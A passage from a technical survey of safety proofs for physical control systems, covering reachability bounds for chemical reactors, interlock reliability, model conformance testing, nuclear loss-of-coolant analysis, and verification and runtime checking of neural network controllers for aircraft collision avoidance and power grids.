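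At each moment, the algorithm has a range for every concentration. To find the slope of the upper curve for one substance, it sets that substance to its upper limit and uses the conservation laws to narrow the ranges of the others. For A and B, this narrows the range of B to the single value 1 − A. The algorithm then uses interval arithmetic to find the fastest possible rise within the narrowed ranges. A model with six substances needs twelve curves, and a standard differential equation solver can calculate them all in one run.

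One standard test is a network in which one enzyme converts a substance into another form and a second enzyme converts it back. The model tracks six concentrations, and each of its six rate constants may lie anywhere in a tenfold range. Three totals stay fixed: the amount of each enzyme, free or attached to the substance, and the amount of the substance in all its forms.

The way we write these laws affects the result. The equations x + y = 0 and x − y = 0 together imply that x and y are both zero. But the algorithm uses one equation at a time, and if x and y may both lie between −1 and 1, neither equation alone narrows either range. Shen therefore combines the laws into forms that narrow the ranges more. For the six concentrations, this means solving 90 small optimisation problems once, before the main calculation. Harwood, Scott and Barton, in *Bounds on Reachable Sets Using Ordinary Differential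 Equations with Linear Programs Embedded*, instead solve such problems throughout the calculation, which lets them apply all the laws together but requires more computing.

### Adding totals that the model does not conserve

Some processes have few conservation laws or none. For these processes, Shen and Scott (*Rapid and accurate reachability analysis for nonlinear dynamic systems*, 2017) add new variables to the model, each defined as a combination of the existing ones. These definitions work like conservation laws because they link quantities that the calculation would otherwise treat as independent.

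Shen tests this on a chain of reactions in which A turns into B, B into C, and so on up to J, with each of the nine rate constants known only to within a factor of ten. The total of all ten substances is fixed, but using this fact hardly tightens the bounds. Adding eight running totals (A + B, A + B + C, and so on) makes them much tighter. Each total is affected by only one reaction. For example, A + B changes only when B turns into C, because turning A into B leaves the total the same.

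In a continuous stirred tank, material flows in and out, so the contents have no fixed total. Shen's example has two reactions, A + B → C and A + C → D. Neither reaction changes the combination 2B + C − A, so it depends only on the flow through the tank, and we can bound it without knowing the reaction rates. In the long run, it must lie between 0.25 and 0.55 moles per litre for the example's range of inlet concentrations, even though one rate constant is uncertain by a factor of five.

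The largest improvement was for a five-stage column that transfers a dissolved substance from one liquid to another. Without added variables, the bounds grew so fast that the program failed partway through. Shen added a variable for the total amount of the substance in each stage, which the transfer between the liquids does not change, and obtained nearly exact bounds.

The running times, on a desktop workstation, were:

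| Test system | One simulation | Basic bounds | Bounds with added variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme network | 0.004 s | 0.014 s | 0.073 s |
| Ten-substance chain | 0.002 s | 0.013 s | 0.8 s |
| Stirred tank | 0.003 s | 0.013 s | 0.10 s |
| Extraction column | 0.04 s | failed | 0.7 s |

Relative to a single simulation, the chain's bounds are the slowest to compute, taking as long as 400 simulations. But trying every combination of just three values for each of its nine rate constants would take 19,683 simulations, or about 39 seconds, and would prove nothing about the values in between.

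Shen judges tightness by comparing the bounds with simulated runs. This is a fair test because the true worst case lies between the most extreme run and the bound, so the gap between those two is at least as large as the actual slack. As with the train controller, the proof does not cover the computer's numerical errors.

Scott (2019) acknowledges in *Rapid and Accurate Uncertainty Propagation for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* that choosing the new variables can take considerable insight. He and Shen developed a method that constructs these variables automatically from the sensitivity of each concentration to each uncertain constant. With this method, the slack shrinks with the square of the uncertainty, so halving a small uncertainty cuts the slack to about a quarter.

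### Heat and imperfect mixing

The test reactions have fixed ranges for their rate constants, but a real rate constant rises steeply with temperature. With a typical activation energy of 80 kJ per mole, warming a reaction from 25 to 48 °C increases its rate constant tenfold. A tenfold range that starts at the 25 °C value therefore covers a rise of only 23 °C, while the peroxide solution could heat itself by 72 °C. A proof that unreacted material stays scarce at the normal temperature may not hold in a runaway. To cover a runaway, the model must include temperature as another variable, with its own upper and lower curves.

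Process models also often combine differential equations with algebraic ones, such as those relating a liquid to the vapour above it. Scott's 2012 thesis, *Reachability analysis and deterministic global optimization of differential-algebraic systems*, extended the interval methods to one common class of such models.

All of these models assume that concentrations are uniform throughout each vessel or stage. In a large tank, a poorly stirred corner may be much hotter or more concentrated than the average. A model that describes such differences has infinitely many state variables, because every point in the tank has its own concentration. *Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction--Diffusion Systems* (2026) replaces a model of this kind with a finite set of equations and adds a proven limit on the resulting error, so its bounds are sound for the original model. It leaves to future work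 coupled systems, such as a reactor in which several substances and the temperature affect one another.

### Controllers with a safety constraint

If a bound shows that an uncontrolled reaction could become dangerous, a controller has to prevent it. Many plants use model predictive control. At regular intervals, the controller measures the process, uses a model to predict the effects of possible sequences of settings, and applies the first step of the sequence that best meets its objective. This alone does not guarantee safety, because that sequence may lead to a state from which the controller cannot recover after the prediction ends.

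Researchers therefore add constraints to the optimisation. One kind requires a Lyapunov function, like those used for power grids, to fall at least as fast as it would under a simple controller known to stabilise the model. The simple controller also serves as a fallback if the optimisation fails. Another kind uses a barrier function to keep the process away from states the specification forbids.

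Such a constraint has to account for the reaction's own heating, disturbances and the limits of cooling. In an invented example, each degree above a reactor's target temperature makes it heat up by another 0.1 °C per minute. Disturbances in the feed can add up to 0.5 °C per minute, and extra cooling can remove up to 2 °C per minute. At 15 °C above the target, the reaction and the worst disturbance together add 2 °C per minute, so full cooling can only just hold the temperature. The controller must never let the reactor get more than 15 °C above the target.

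If the controller makes a decision every minute, it can leave the extra cooling off only while the reactor is less than 13.1 °C above the target. Otherwise the temperature might pass the limit before the next decision. With ten minutes between decisions, the threshold drops to 2.4 °C. Delay reduces the safety margin here, as it does for a train. The margin also shrinks if deposits on the cooling pipes halve the extra cooling, because the reactor can then recover from at most 5 °C above the target.

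For more realistic models, the theorems typically state that the reactor stays within a region around its target if disturbances are small enough and the controller acts often enough. The constants in these proofs tend to be very conservative, so researchers often choose the interval between control actions by simulation. The theorem then shows that some interval is safe, but not necessarily the one they chose. Published demonstrations commonly simulate a single stirred tank with one heat-releasing reaction, and they have the same limits as the simulated train tests.

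### Interlocks and safety integrity levels

Plants do not usually rely on the main controller for safety. They add separate interlocks, each with a sensor, a logic unit and a device such as a valve that shuts off the feed. The standard for these systems in the process industries, IEC 61511, sets requirements according to how likely an interlock is to fail when the plant needs it. For interlocks that have to act no more than about once a year, the levels are:

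| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A valve can be stuck for months before anyone notices, because it rarely has to move. If these faults occur at a rate λ and technicians test the valve at intervals of T, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the probability that the valve is stuck when needed is about λT/2. With one fault per hundred years and a test every year, this is 0.005, which is within the range for level 2. With a test every four years, it is 0.02, which meets only level 1. The sensor and the logic unit add their own probabilities of failure.

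A second shut-off valve adds limited protection because the same corrosion or maintenance error can disable both valves. If the two failed independently, the average probability that both were stuck would be about (λT)²/3, or 1 in 30,000. If 5 per cent of faults have a common cause, they add 0.00025, which raises the probability to about 1 in 3,600 and accounts for almost all of the remaining risk.

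Engineers combine these figures with estimates of how often the plant will need its interlocks. If the cooling fails once in ten years and the interlock fails on 0.5 per cent of demands, they fail together about once in 2,000 years. A relief valve that fails on 1 per cent of demands would extend the interval to 200,000 years, provided that it fails independently of the cooling and the interlock and is large enough for the runaway.

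The failure rates are easier to check than the one-in-a-billion confidence levels available for trains. A company with a thousand valves that each fail once a century should see about ten failures a year. But these rates cover hardware faults, not design mistakes such as a shut-off temperature set too high. For those, the standard relies mainly on requirements for how engineers design, review and test the system.

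The safety claim for the whole plant is therefore statistical, even where physics sets an absolute limit. In the peroxide example, conservation of energy limits the mixture's temperature rise to about 7 °C once the feed has stopped. But an interlock with a failure probability of 0.005 fails to stop the feed in 0.5 per cent of the cases where it is needed. Peroxide may then continue to accumulate, and the 7 °C limit no longer applies.

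## What do these domains share, and how is the model itself checked?

Seven conditions help make the safety bounds for trains, aircraft, grids and reactors tight. Only trains come close to meeting all seven, and each of the other systems has to compensate for any it doesn't meet.

A model with few variables is easier to bound. A model of a braking train needs little more than the train's position, speed and brake force, and a model of two aircraft in straight flight needs their distance apart, difference in altitude and climb rates. A power grid may have tens of thousands of nodes, but the bounds on its costs are still tight because solvers can handle convex problems of that size. The number of variables is more of a problem after a fault, when a proof about many generators may have to assume that the grid leaves its stable state over the lowest energy barrier.

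It also helps if errors do not grow. Conservation laws can ensure this, as when the fixed total of A and B cut the upper bound on A from 10 units to 2/3. Damping also helps by bringing different runs of the model closer together. In a reactor close to runaway, the runs move apart. The reactor in the earlier example heated itself by another 0.1 °C per minute for each degree above its target. Without extra cooling, an error of 1 °C in its starting temperature would grow to 20 °C in half an hour. If the reactor returned towards its target at the same rate, the error would shrink to 0.05 °C.

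Two aircraft have no such damping to keep them apart, but an error in climb rate builds up slowly. An error of 5 ft/s becomes 50 ft in ten seconds, which is half the required vertical separation. A short horizon, the time over which the bound has to hold, limits how far the error can grow. An avoidance manoeuvre takes perhaps 10 to 30 seconds, and a grid fault has to clear in a fraction of a second. Chemical batches can run for hours, so limits that do not widen with time, such as the adiabatic temperature rise, are especially useful for them.

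Engineers should be able to measure the constants in separate tests. They can measure the heat of a reaction in a laboratory, and the inertia of a generator before it joins a grid. A pilot's reaction time is not such a constant, and in radar data it often differs from the five seconds that the ACAS X model assumes. Freight trains are a partial exception, because engineers can test the brakes but the onboard computer rarely has the results for the train's own cars.

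Disturbances need limits that physics or construction enforces. A train never meets a slope steeper than the steepest one on its line, and an intruder aircraft cannot accelerate harder than its engines and wings allow. Electricity demand has no physical limit close to its usual value, so grid operators take its range from past records.

The specification has to be precise, like a stopping point, a maximum temperature, or the space around an aircraft that no other aircraft may enter. But the developers of ACAS X also wanted to avoid disturbing pilots, and no theorem determines how much added risk is acceptable for one fewer alert.

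The last condition is that the system has a safe state to fall back on. A stopped train is safe if its brakes can hold it on the slope. But an aircraft cannot stop in flight, shutting down a grid causes the blackout its controller is supposed to prevent, and a chemical reactor keeps reacting after the feed stops. For these systems, showing that the controller can switch everything off in time is not enough to establish safety.

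| | Trains | Aircraft | Power grids | Chemical processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tightness | Track map and gradual build-up of brake force | Straight flight, which leaves mainly vertical motion to bound | Convex relaxations close to the AC equations | Conservation of matter and energy |
| Main disturbance | Slope and variation in braking | The intruder's manoeuvres and the pilot's response | Changes in demand and equipment failures | Uncertain reaction rates, feed and cooling |
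| Fallback | Stop | A stronger or reversed advisory | Reserve generators, then cutting off some customers | Stop the feed and keep cooling |
| What the proof covers | A model of the motion, and separately, software in service on Paris Metro line 14 | A model, which researchers compared with the score table of a real system | Models of mostly synthetic grids | Models of test reactions and simulated controllers |

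Of the proofs in the table, only those for line 14 cover a system in daily service, and they assume the physics is right. Engineers therefore need other evidence that real behaviour stays within the limits of a physical model.

### Testing the parts and the whole

Engineers can start checking a model by measuring its constants, such as how strongly a car's brakes slow it. They also need to test the whole system, because a model with correct constants can still be wrong if its equations leave something out, such as the time a change in air pressure takes to travel along a train.

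The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Technical Bulletin PTC-14-03* (2014) explains when a computer model can replace field tests of automatic train braking. Field tests are expensive, conditions vary slightly between them, and some scenarios are too dangerous to try. Before using a model instead, engineers must have experts review its assumptions, check the data and the individual parts of the program, and compare its overall predictions with reality. If they have historical data, they can build the model from one part and test it on the rest.

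Full field testing is required again if model and field results differ by more than 15 per cent, or if any train in the field passes its stopping point. According to the bulletin, no theoretical standard defines how accurate a model has to be. For comparison, the verified controller in Kabra and colleagues' trough test allowed about 15 per cent more distance than the simulated train needed, so an error just below the threshold could use up almost all of the margin.

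### Reachset conformance

A percentage threshold applies to a model that predicts a single stopping distance. If the model predicts a reachable set, engineers can apply a stricter test called reachset conformance, in which every recorded trajectory must lie inside the predicted set. If the set contains every state the real system can reach and no unsafe state, the system is safe.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that this kind of containment is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to a real system. It is necessary because, if the real system could reach a state outside the predicted set, a specification that forbids only that state would hold in the model but fail in reality.

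A very large reachable set would easily contain every measurement, but the resulting bound would be useless. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) therefore looks for the smallest reachable sets that still contain them all.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a test bench for car brakes. A hydraulic unit presses the pads against the disk after a 0.14-second delay. The braking torque is the pressure multiplied by the piston area, the effective radius of the disk and the friction coefficient. The dimensions are easy to measure, but friction changes with temperature, water and corrosion.

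The researchers recorded about the first 1.5 seconds of eight braking runs, all from the equivalent of 100 km/h and with the same commanded pressure. They used the same disk and pads but varied the temperature and the surface. Before one run, they wetted the disk and left it to corrode for several days. When they fitted a single set of constants to six of the runs, the mean squared error in pressure was about ten times as large as when they fitted each run separately.

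Lützow and colleagues therefore allowed six terms in the equations to vary, and calculated the smallest ranges for which the predicted sets enclosed all six runs. Three of the ranges were zero. The sets also enclosed the two runs left out of the calculation, but both of those used dry brakes at a moderate starting temperature. The wet, corroded and hottest brakes were all among the six runs used for fitting, and leaving those out instead would have been a harder test.

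Lützow and colleagues also proved that conformant models of separate parts can be joined in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop with a delay to form a conformant model of the whole. For example, they calibrated one model of the hydraulic pressure and another of the friction, then connected them. The combined set was wider than that of a model calibrated as a whole, so testing parts separately loses some tightness.

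### Is conformance testing only sampling?

Proofs are meant to cover every state, which no finite set of tests can do. But if the model itself depends on a finite number of tests, the same problem seems to return. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) accept that finite data cannot certify exact conformance, but argue that we can still bound how often a new run will fall outside the predicted sets.

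If engineers fit d ranges to n runs, a new run lies inside the sets with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

To see why, suppose we fit the ranges to all n + 1 runs, including the new one. At most d of these runs determine the result, and removing any other run leaves it unchanged. If the new run comes from the same source as the rest, it is as likely as any other to be decisive, so the probability that it is decisive is at most d/(n + 1). If it is not, the ranges fitted without it already cover it. The argument does not assume any particular distribution of errors.

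With six ranges and six runs, as in the brake experiment, the formula guarantees a probability of only 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more runs. A 95 per cent guarantee would take 119 runs, and a 99.9 per cent guarantee would take 5,999. Each additional range increases the number of runs needed, so a model with few uncertain terms is also easier to check.

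Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested the formula on measurements from an industrial robot. They fitted seven ranges to 200 short runs, which guarantees that the resulting models cover about 97 per cent of new runs on average. In the test, the models covered about 98 per cent. Each run contained only five measurements, 0.1 seconds apart, so the test provides little evidence about longer movements.

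Sampling has to establish less here than in ordinary testing, only a few ranges. A proof can then cover every combination of values within those ranges, including combinations that were never tested. This works well for ordinary variation between runs but much less well for rare failures. With six ranges, showing that such failures occur in at most one in a million runs would take about six million runs. The formula also stops applying if operating conditions change, because new runs then come from a different distribution than the sampled ones.

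### Predicting the effect of a change

Lützow and colleagues made such a change in the brake experiment by doubling the gain of the pressure controller, which determines how strongly it responds to an error in pressure. In the next run, the pressure rose faster and left the predicted set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They widened the ranges to include this run, but a new statistical guarantee would need more runs with the changed controller.

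Engineers can allow for some changes before they have new data. The delay in the hydraulic unit is a separate parameter in the equations, so they can enter a longer delay for a different unit and recalculate the set. The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict the pressure from earlier measurements. Its sets were wider than those of the physics-based model, and it has no delay parameter that an engineer could change.

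The physics-based equations are a mechanistic model, which represents separate causes by separate terms. A correlational model only describes which quantities have varied together. Suppose a railway runs its light trains at 25 m/s and its heavy ones at 20 m/s. The light trains brake at 0.5 m/s² and the heavy ones at 0.32 m/s², so both take 625 m to stop. Someone who compared only load and stopping distance would conclude that load makes no difference.

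If the railway then lets its heavy trains run at 25 m/s, the correlation still predicts 625 m. The formula v²/(2b) gives 977 m, because it treats speed and braking separately. The correlation was accurate for the old timetable, but it depended on the railway's practice of running heavy trains more slowly.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes a similar point about models that AI systems learn from data. Such a model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with a higher risk of collision. But to judge whether a vehicle is safe, engineers need to know how the risk would change if visibility got worse.

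A mechanistic model can also fail if the change affects something the model leaves out. The 977 m prediction assumes that the brakes work as well at the higher speed, but they may not if they overheat.

### From worst-case assumptions to a stated uncertainty

Nuclear engineers depend heavily on mechanistic models because they cannot rehearse a serious accident in a working power station. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops. The emergency cooling system must keep the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

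In 1974, when there was little experimental evidence about loss-of-coolant accidents, US regulators required a deliberately pessimistic calculation. The rules, known as Appendix K, assumed that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, that decay heat was 20 per cent above the standard estimate, and that the emergency cooling equipment had suffered its most damaging single failure. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* explains that such a model gives an upper bound on the temperature but is unsuitable for predicting what would happen. When that analysis was written, nobody had quantified the safety margin.

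Later experiments suggested that the pessimistic assumptions added hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit to the predicted temperature, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000). A final rule in the Federal Register (1988) stated that the old requirements were restricting some reactors unnecessarily. It let operators use a realistic model instead if they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Engineers call this best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis.

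The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a probability of 95 per cent high enough, and *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* reports that the industry has generally accepted this threshold. One way to apply it is to run the model 59 times with inputs drawn at random from their estimated distributions. The probability that all 59 temperatures fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so the highest is at or above that percentile with 95 per cent confidence. This method accounts for uncertain inputs but cannot reveal an error in the equations.

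Suppose, for illustration, that the pessimistic model predicts a maximum of 2,150 °F, which is 50 °F below the limit, while the 95th percentile from a realistic model is 1,800 °F. Using the realistic model increases the operator's margin from 50 °F to 400 °F. The NRC estimated that each 1 per cent increase in power raises the maximum temperature by about 15 °F, so running the reactor at 5 per cent higher power would use about 75 °F of that margin.

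One critic of the 1988 rule objected that it served only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that the old margins had been appropriate when uncertainty was great, but that keeping them could divert resources from improving safety elsewhere. It believed the safety benefits were substantial but admitted they were hard to quantify. Its staff also judged that a 5 per cent increase in power would add negligible risk.

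The objection has some merit, because a large margin may also protect against effects that nobody has thought of, whereas an uncertainty analysis covers only the effects that engineers include. The NRC did not require operators to switch, and in 2000 most analyses still used Appendix K.

The 1988 rule also requires operators to keep reporting errors in their models. If corrections change the calculated maximum temperature by more than 50 °F in total, operators must report the corrections within 30 days. Increases and decreases do not cancel out, so corrections of +40 °F and −40 °F count as 80 °F. The NRC counts them this way because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model.

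In 2000, the NRC also relaxed the requirement to assume 102 per cent power. It had found no explanation for the 2 per cent margin in the records of the original decision, but concluded that it was meant to cover errors in measuring power. Operators calculate a reactor's power partly from the flow of water into its steam generators or reactor vessel, and new ultrasonic meters could measure this flow more accurately. The Comanche Peak power station had already received an exemption on this basis.

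Suppose a reactor is licensed to produce 3,000 MW of heat, so the old rule required an analysis at 3,060 MW. If its operator can show that the power measurement is off by at most 0.6 per cent, the same analysis covers operation at 3,040 MW. The operator still needs approval for the increase and must correct the problem, for example by reducing power, if the measurement error exceeds what the analysis assumes.

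## Can a learned controller inherit the guarantee?

Most proofs so far concern controllers with explicit rules, such as the stopping formula for trains. A neural network has no rule an engineer could read. It calculates its output from thousands of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Matching those examples does not show how the network behaves on other inputs.

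Engineers can connect a learned controller to a safety proof in two ways. They can verify the network itself, treating it as a mathematical function, or they can leave it unverified and put a checker between it and the machine. Checkers have been in service longer, although the best-known one guards a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

### What Reluplex proved about single outputs

Aircraft collision avoidance became a standard test for verifying neural networks because researchers used networks there to save memory. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, gives turn advisories using a score table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace an early version of the table in less than 3 MB. Each network takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and returns a score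 for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier for these networks. Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which ReLUs were outputting zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula that a standard algorithm could check quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore temporarily allows some ReLUs to have wrong outputs and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing. Often, it had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

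Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours altogether. Another property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. For a third property, it found an input for which a network's output differed from the table's, confirming a fault that had already appeared in simulations. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and although it monitored the accumulated error, the researchers acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

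None of these results shows that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Suppose a network alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It would satisfy the property about an intruder straight ahead, because it would never output "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would keep flying almost directly at the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to include the motion of the aircraft.

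Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, added some of this motion by giving Reluplex simplified regions in which each advisory is safe. They found thousands of unsafe advisories in networks trained on an illustrative avoidance policy. The original ten properties are still used as a benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 problems based on them, each about a single network.

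### Following the advice to a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the network gives its next advisory based on the new position. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship obeys every advisory at once. A real system must handle worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

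The analysis worked backwards from collisions, divided into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the network there. If the network would have given a different advisory from the one that path required, that path to the collision was impossible. Otherwise the program went back another second, and continued until no paths were left or one reached a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where an encounter can begin.

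Bak and Tran kept the number of cases finite by rounding the positions, speeds and angles before feeding them to the network. The program then only had to run the network on each rounded input, so the method works for a network of any size or design.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When the researchers replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a slow ownship turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but this was too late. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path and would have avoided a collision, but the system turned it back.

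Random simulation rarely finds such cases. On average, 17 out of every 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude ended in a collision. Across 150 million of these encounters, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s.

Bak and Tran then limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and proved that the rounded system was safe, which took 32 minutes. They found that the original networks allowed a collision just below this range, at 964 ft/s. The proof therefore covers only the modified system, and only at high speeds. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s, which would cross the 1,000 ft forbidden zone in half a second. The researchers say they could extend the analysis to continuous time.

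Other closed-loop proofs have succeeded for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) reports proofs for networks inspired by ACAS X, under limits on how the aircraft can move. Relaxing those limits led to potentially unsafe encounters.

The results can be much worse if the intruder is trying to cause a collision. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network for this situation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They identified 185,000 small regions of the state space where the ownship could escape only by choosing the right action immediately. They could verify the network in only 21,400 of these regions, and found counterexamples in more than 90 per cent of the others. Only 9.9 per cent of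 randomly sampled encounters entered such a region, so a controller with these faults could still do well in ordinary tests.

### The worst case of a power flow network

Neural networks can also predict the cheapest generator settings for a power grid, often hundreds or thousands of times faster than an ordinary solver. The lower bounds on cost described earlier do not show whether the predicted settings would overload a line or a generator. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) calculates the largest overload that a neural network's predictions could cause over a given range of demand.

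They did this with mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Consider a ReLU whose input x lies between −4 and 6. With a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, we can describe its output z by four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ 6b and z ≤ x + 4(1 − b).

If b is 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal x. Writing every ReLU this way turns the network into a set of linear inequalities with one binary variable per ReLU. A solver can then search for the demand that causes the largest violation and prove that no other demand causes a larger one.

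Venzke and colleagues used neural networks with three layers of 50 ReLUs, for grids of up to 300 nodes, and let each load vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. They compared the true worst-case violation with the worst violation among 100,000 random samples. On average, the true violation was 6.7 times as large. In the most extreme case, the line limits of a 118-node grid, the largest overload in the samples was 15.6 MW, but the true maximum was 510.8 MW.

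Sampling misses these cases because they lie at the edge of the permitted range of demand. The 118-node grid has 99 loads. If they vary independently, the chance that a random sample puts every load in the tenth of its range nearest a particular corner is 1 in 10⁹⁹. A possible remedy is to train the network on a wider range of demand than it will meet in use. When the researchers cut 8 percentage points from each end of the range for three of the grids, the worst violations fell by more than 80 per cent.

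The calculation took about five minutes on average on a laptop. Its answer is exact only for the DC model, so it is not a sound bound for a real grid. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) reduced the violations by penalising networks during training for breaking the optimality conditions, but it also used the DC model.

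### The same question for alternating current

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved to the AC equations and to grids of up to 793 nodes. Exact optimisation is too slow at this size, so they used a verifier that bounds each ReLU and each product of voltages above and below with simpler functions. This gives an upper limit on the violation, which may be well above the true worst case. They also calculated a rougher version of this limit during training and penalised the network when the limit was high.

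The table gives results for networks with three hidden layers that predict every voltage in the grid. The violations are the largest amounts by which a generator's active power could exceed its limits, in units that are normally 100 MW for these test grids. The test results and training times are for the networks trained with the extra penalty.

| Grid | ReLUs per layer | Worst in 5,000 tests | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, extra penalty | Training time |
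|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 100 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 | 1.6 hours |
| 118 nodes | 100 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 | 1.5 hours |
| 300 nodes | 150 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 | 8.0 hours |
| 793 nodes | 250 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 | 28.3 hours |

With ordinary training, the limit for the 793-node grid is vacuous because it allows an error of 382,000 MW, when the grid's total load is about 13,000 MW. The extra penalty reduces the limit to 466 MW and lengthens training by 42 per cent. The verifier ran for at most 300 seconds on the two larger grids and 100 seconds on the others, so more computing time might lower the limits further.

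Giraud and colleagues say that they verified all the operational constraints. They calculated a limit on every kind of violation, but did not prove that the networks obey every constraint. They proved that no line is overloaded on the 57-node grid. On the 793-node grid, however, the proven limit allows a voltage to be outside its permitted range by 35 per cent of the nominal value, on top of the usual 10 per cent allowance. The worst violation in the tests was 5 per cent, so the true worst case could be anywhere from 5 to 35 per cent.

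The predictions for the 793-node grid also fail to match demand at individual nodes, with an average error of about 15 per cent for active power. A second design avoids this by predicting only the generator settings and using an ordinary power flow solver to calculate the rest. But the verifier cannot analyse the solver's repeated calculations, so it can check the generator settings but not the resulting line flows.

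The researchers point out that generator settings need this kind of proof least, because a simple program can lower any setting that exceeds its limit to that limit. The network can then be wrong without overloading a generator. Voltages and line flows follow from the physics of the whole grid, so no program can correct them individually this way.

### A checker and a fallback

*Safety nets* for collision avoidance are slightly more complicated than a guard that cuts a setting back to its limit. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every grid point in simplified versions of the ACAS X tables and listed the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system checks this list first and runs the network only if the list has no matching entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the table entries,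 so their lists were short.

The combined system is guaranteed to match the original table at the grid points, but not between them. Matching the table does not make the system safe either, because the ACAS X table itself contains billions of counterexamples to safety.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, checks safety directly. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Before each decision takes effect, the switch:

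1. predicts every state the system could reach before the next decision;
2. checks that the fallback could still keep the system safe from all of those states;
3. allows the decision if it could, and otherwise hands control to the fallback.

In the invented reactor described earlier, such a switch would let a neural network leave the extra cooling off for a minute when the temperature is 12 °C above the target. It would not allow this at 14 °C above, because the temperature could then pass 15 °C above the target, the highest point from which full cooling can bring it back. However faulty the network is, it cannot take the modelled reactor past that limit.

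This works only if engineers know in advance all the states from which the fallback can recover. Those states are hard to determine if the fallback is complicated, for example a program that plans a new escape route each time. Stanley Bak, who analysed the ACAS Xu networks with Tran, helped develop a variant for such cases called Black-Box Simplex, which requires no proof about either controller.

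In Black-Box Simplex, the main controller proposes a command, and the fallback produces a complete plan to follow it. The checker predicts the result of carrying out the command and then the plan. If the system would stay safe throughout and end in a state where it can remain safe, such as standing still, the checker allows the command and saves the plan. If not, the system carries out the plan it saved at the previous step. That plan has already passed the check, so the system always has a safe plan to follow, even if the fallback later produces a useless one. The drawback is that the computer has to finish checking a whole plan before each command is due.

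### Monitors derived from a proof

The switch needs a condition that implies safety and that a computer can check quickly. ModelPlex, the method Platzer and his colleagues use to derive monitors from safety proofs, supplies this condition. As Mitsch (2018) explains in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, most of the difficult calculation takes place in advance. The monitor then only has to do simple arithmetic on sensor readings and the controller's outputs.

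*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the example of a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. The monitor always accepts full braking and applies the train controller's rule to any other acceleration.

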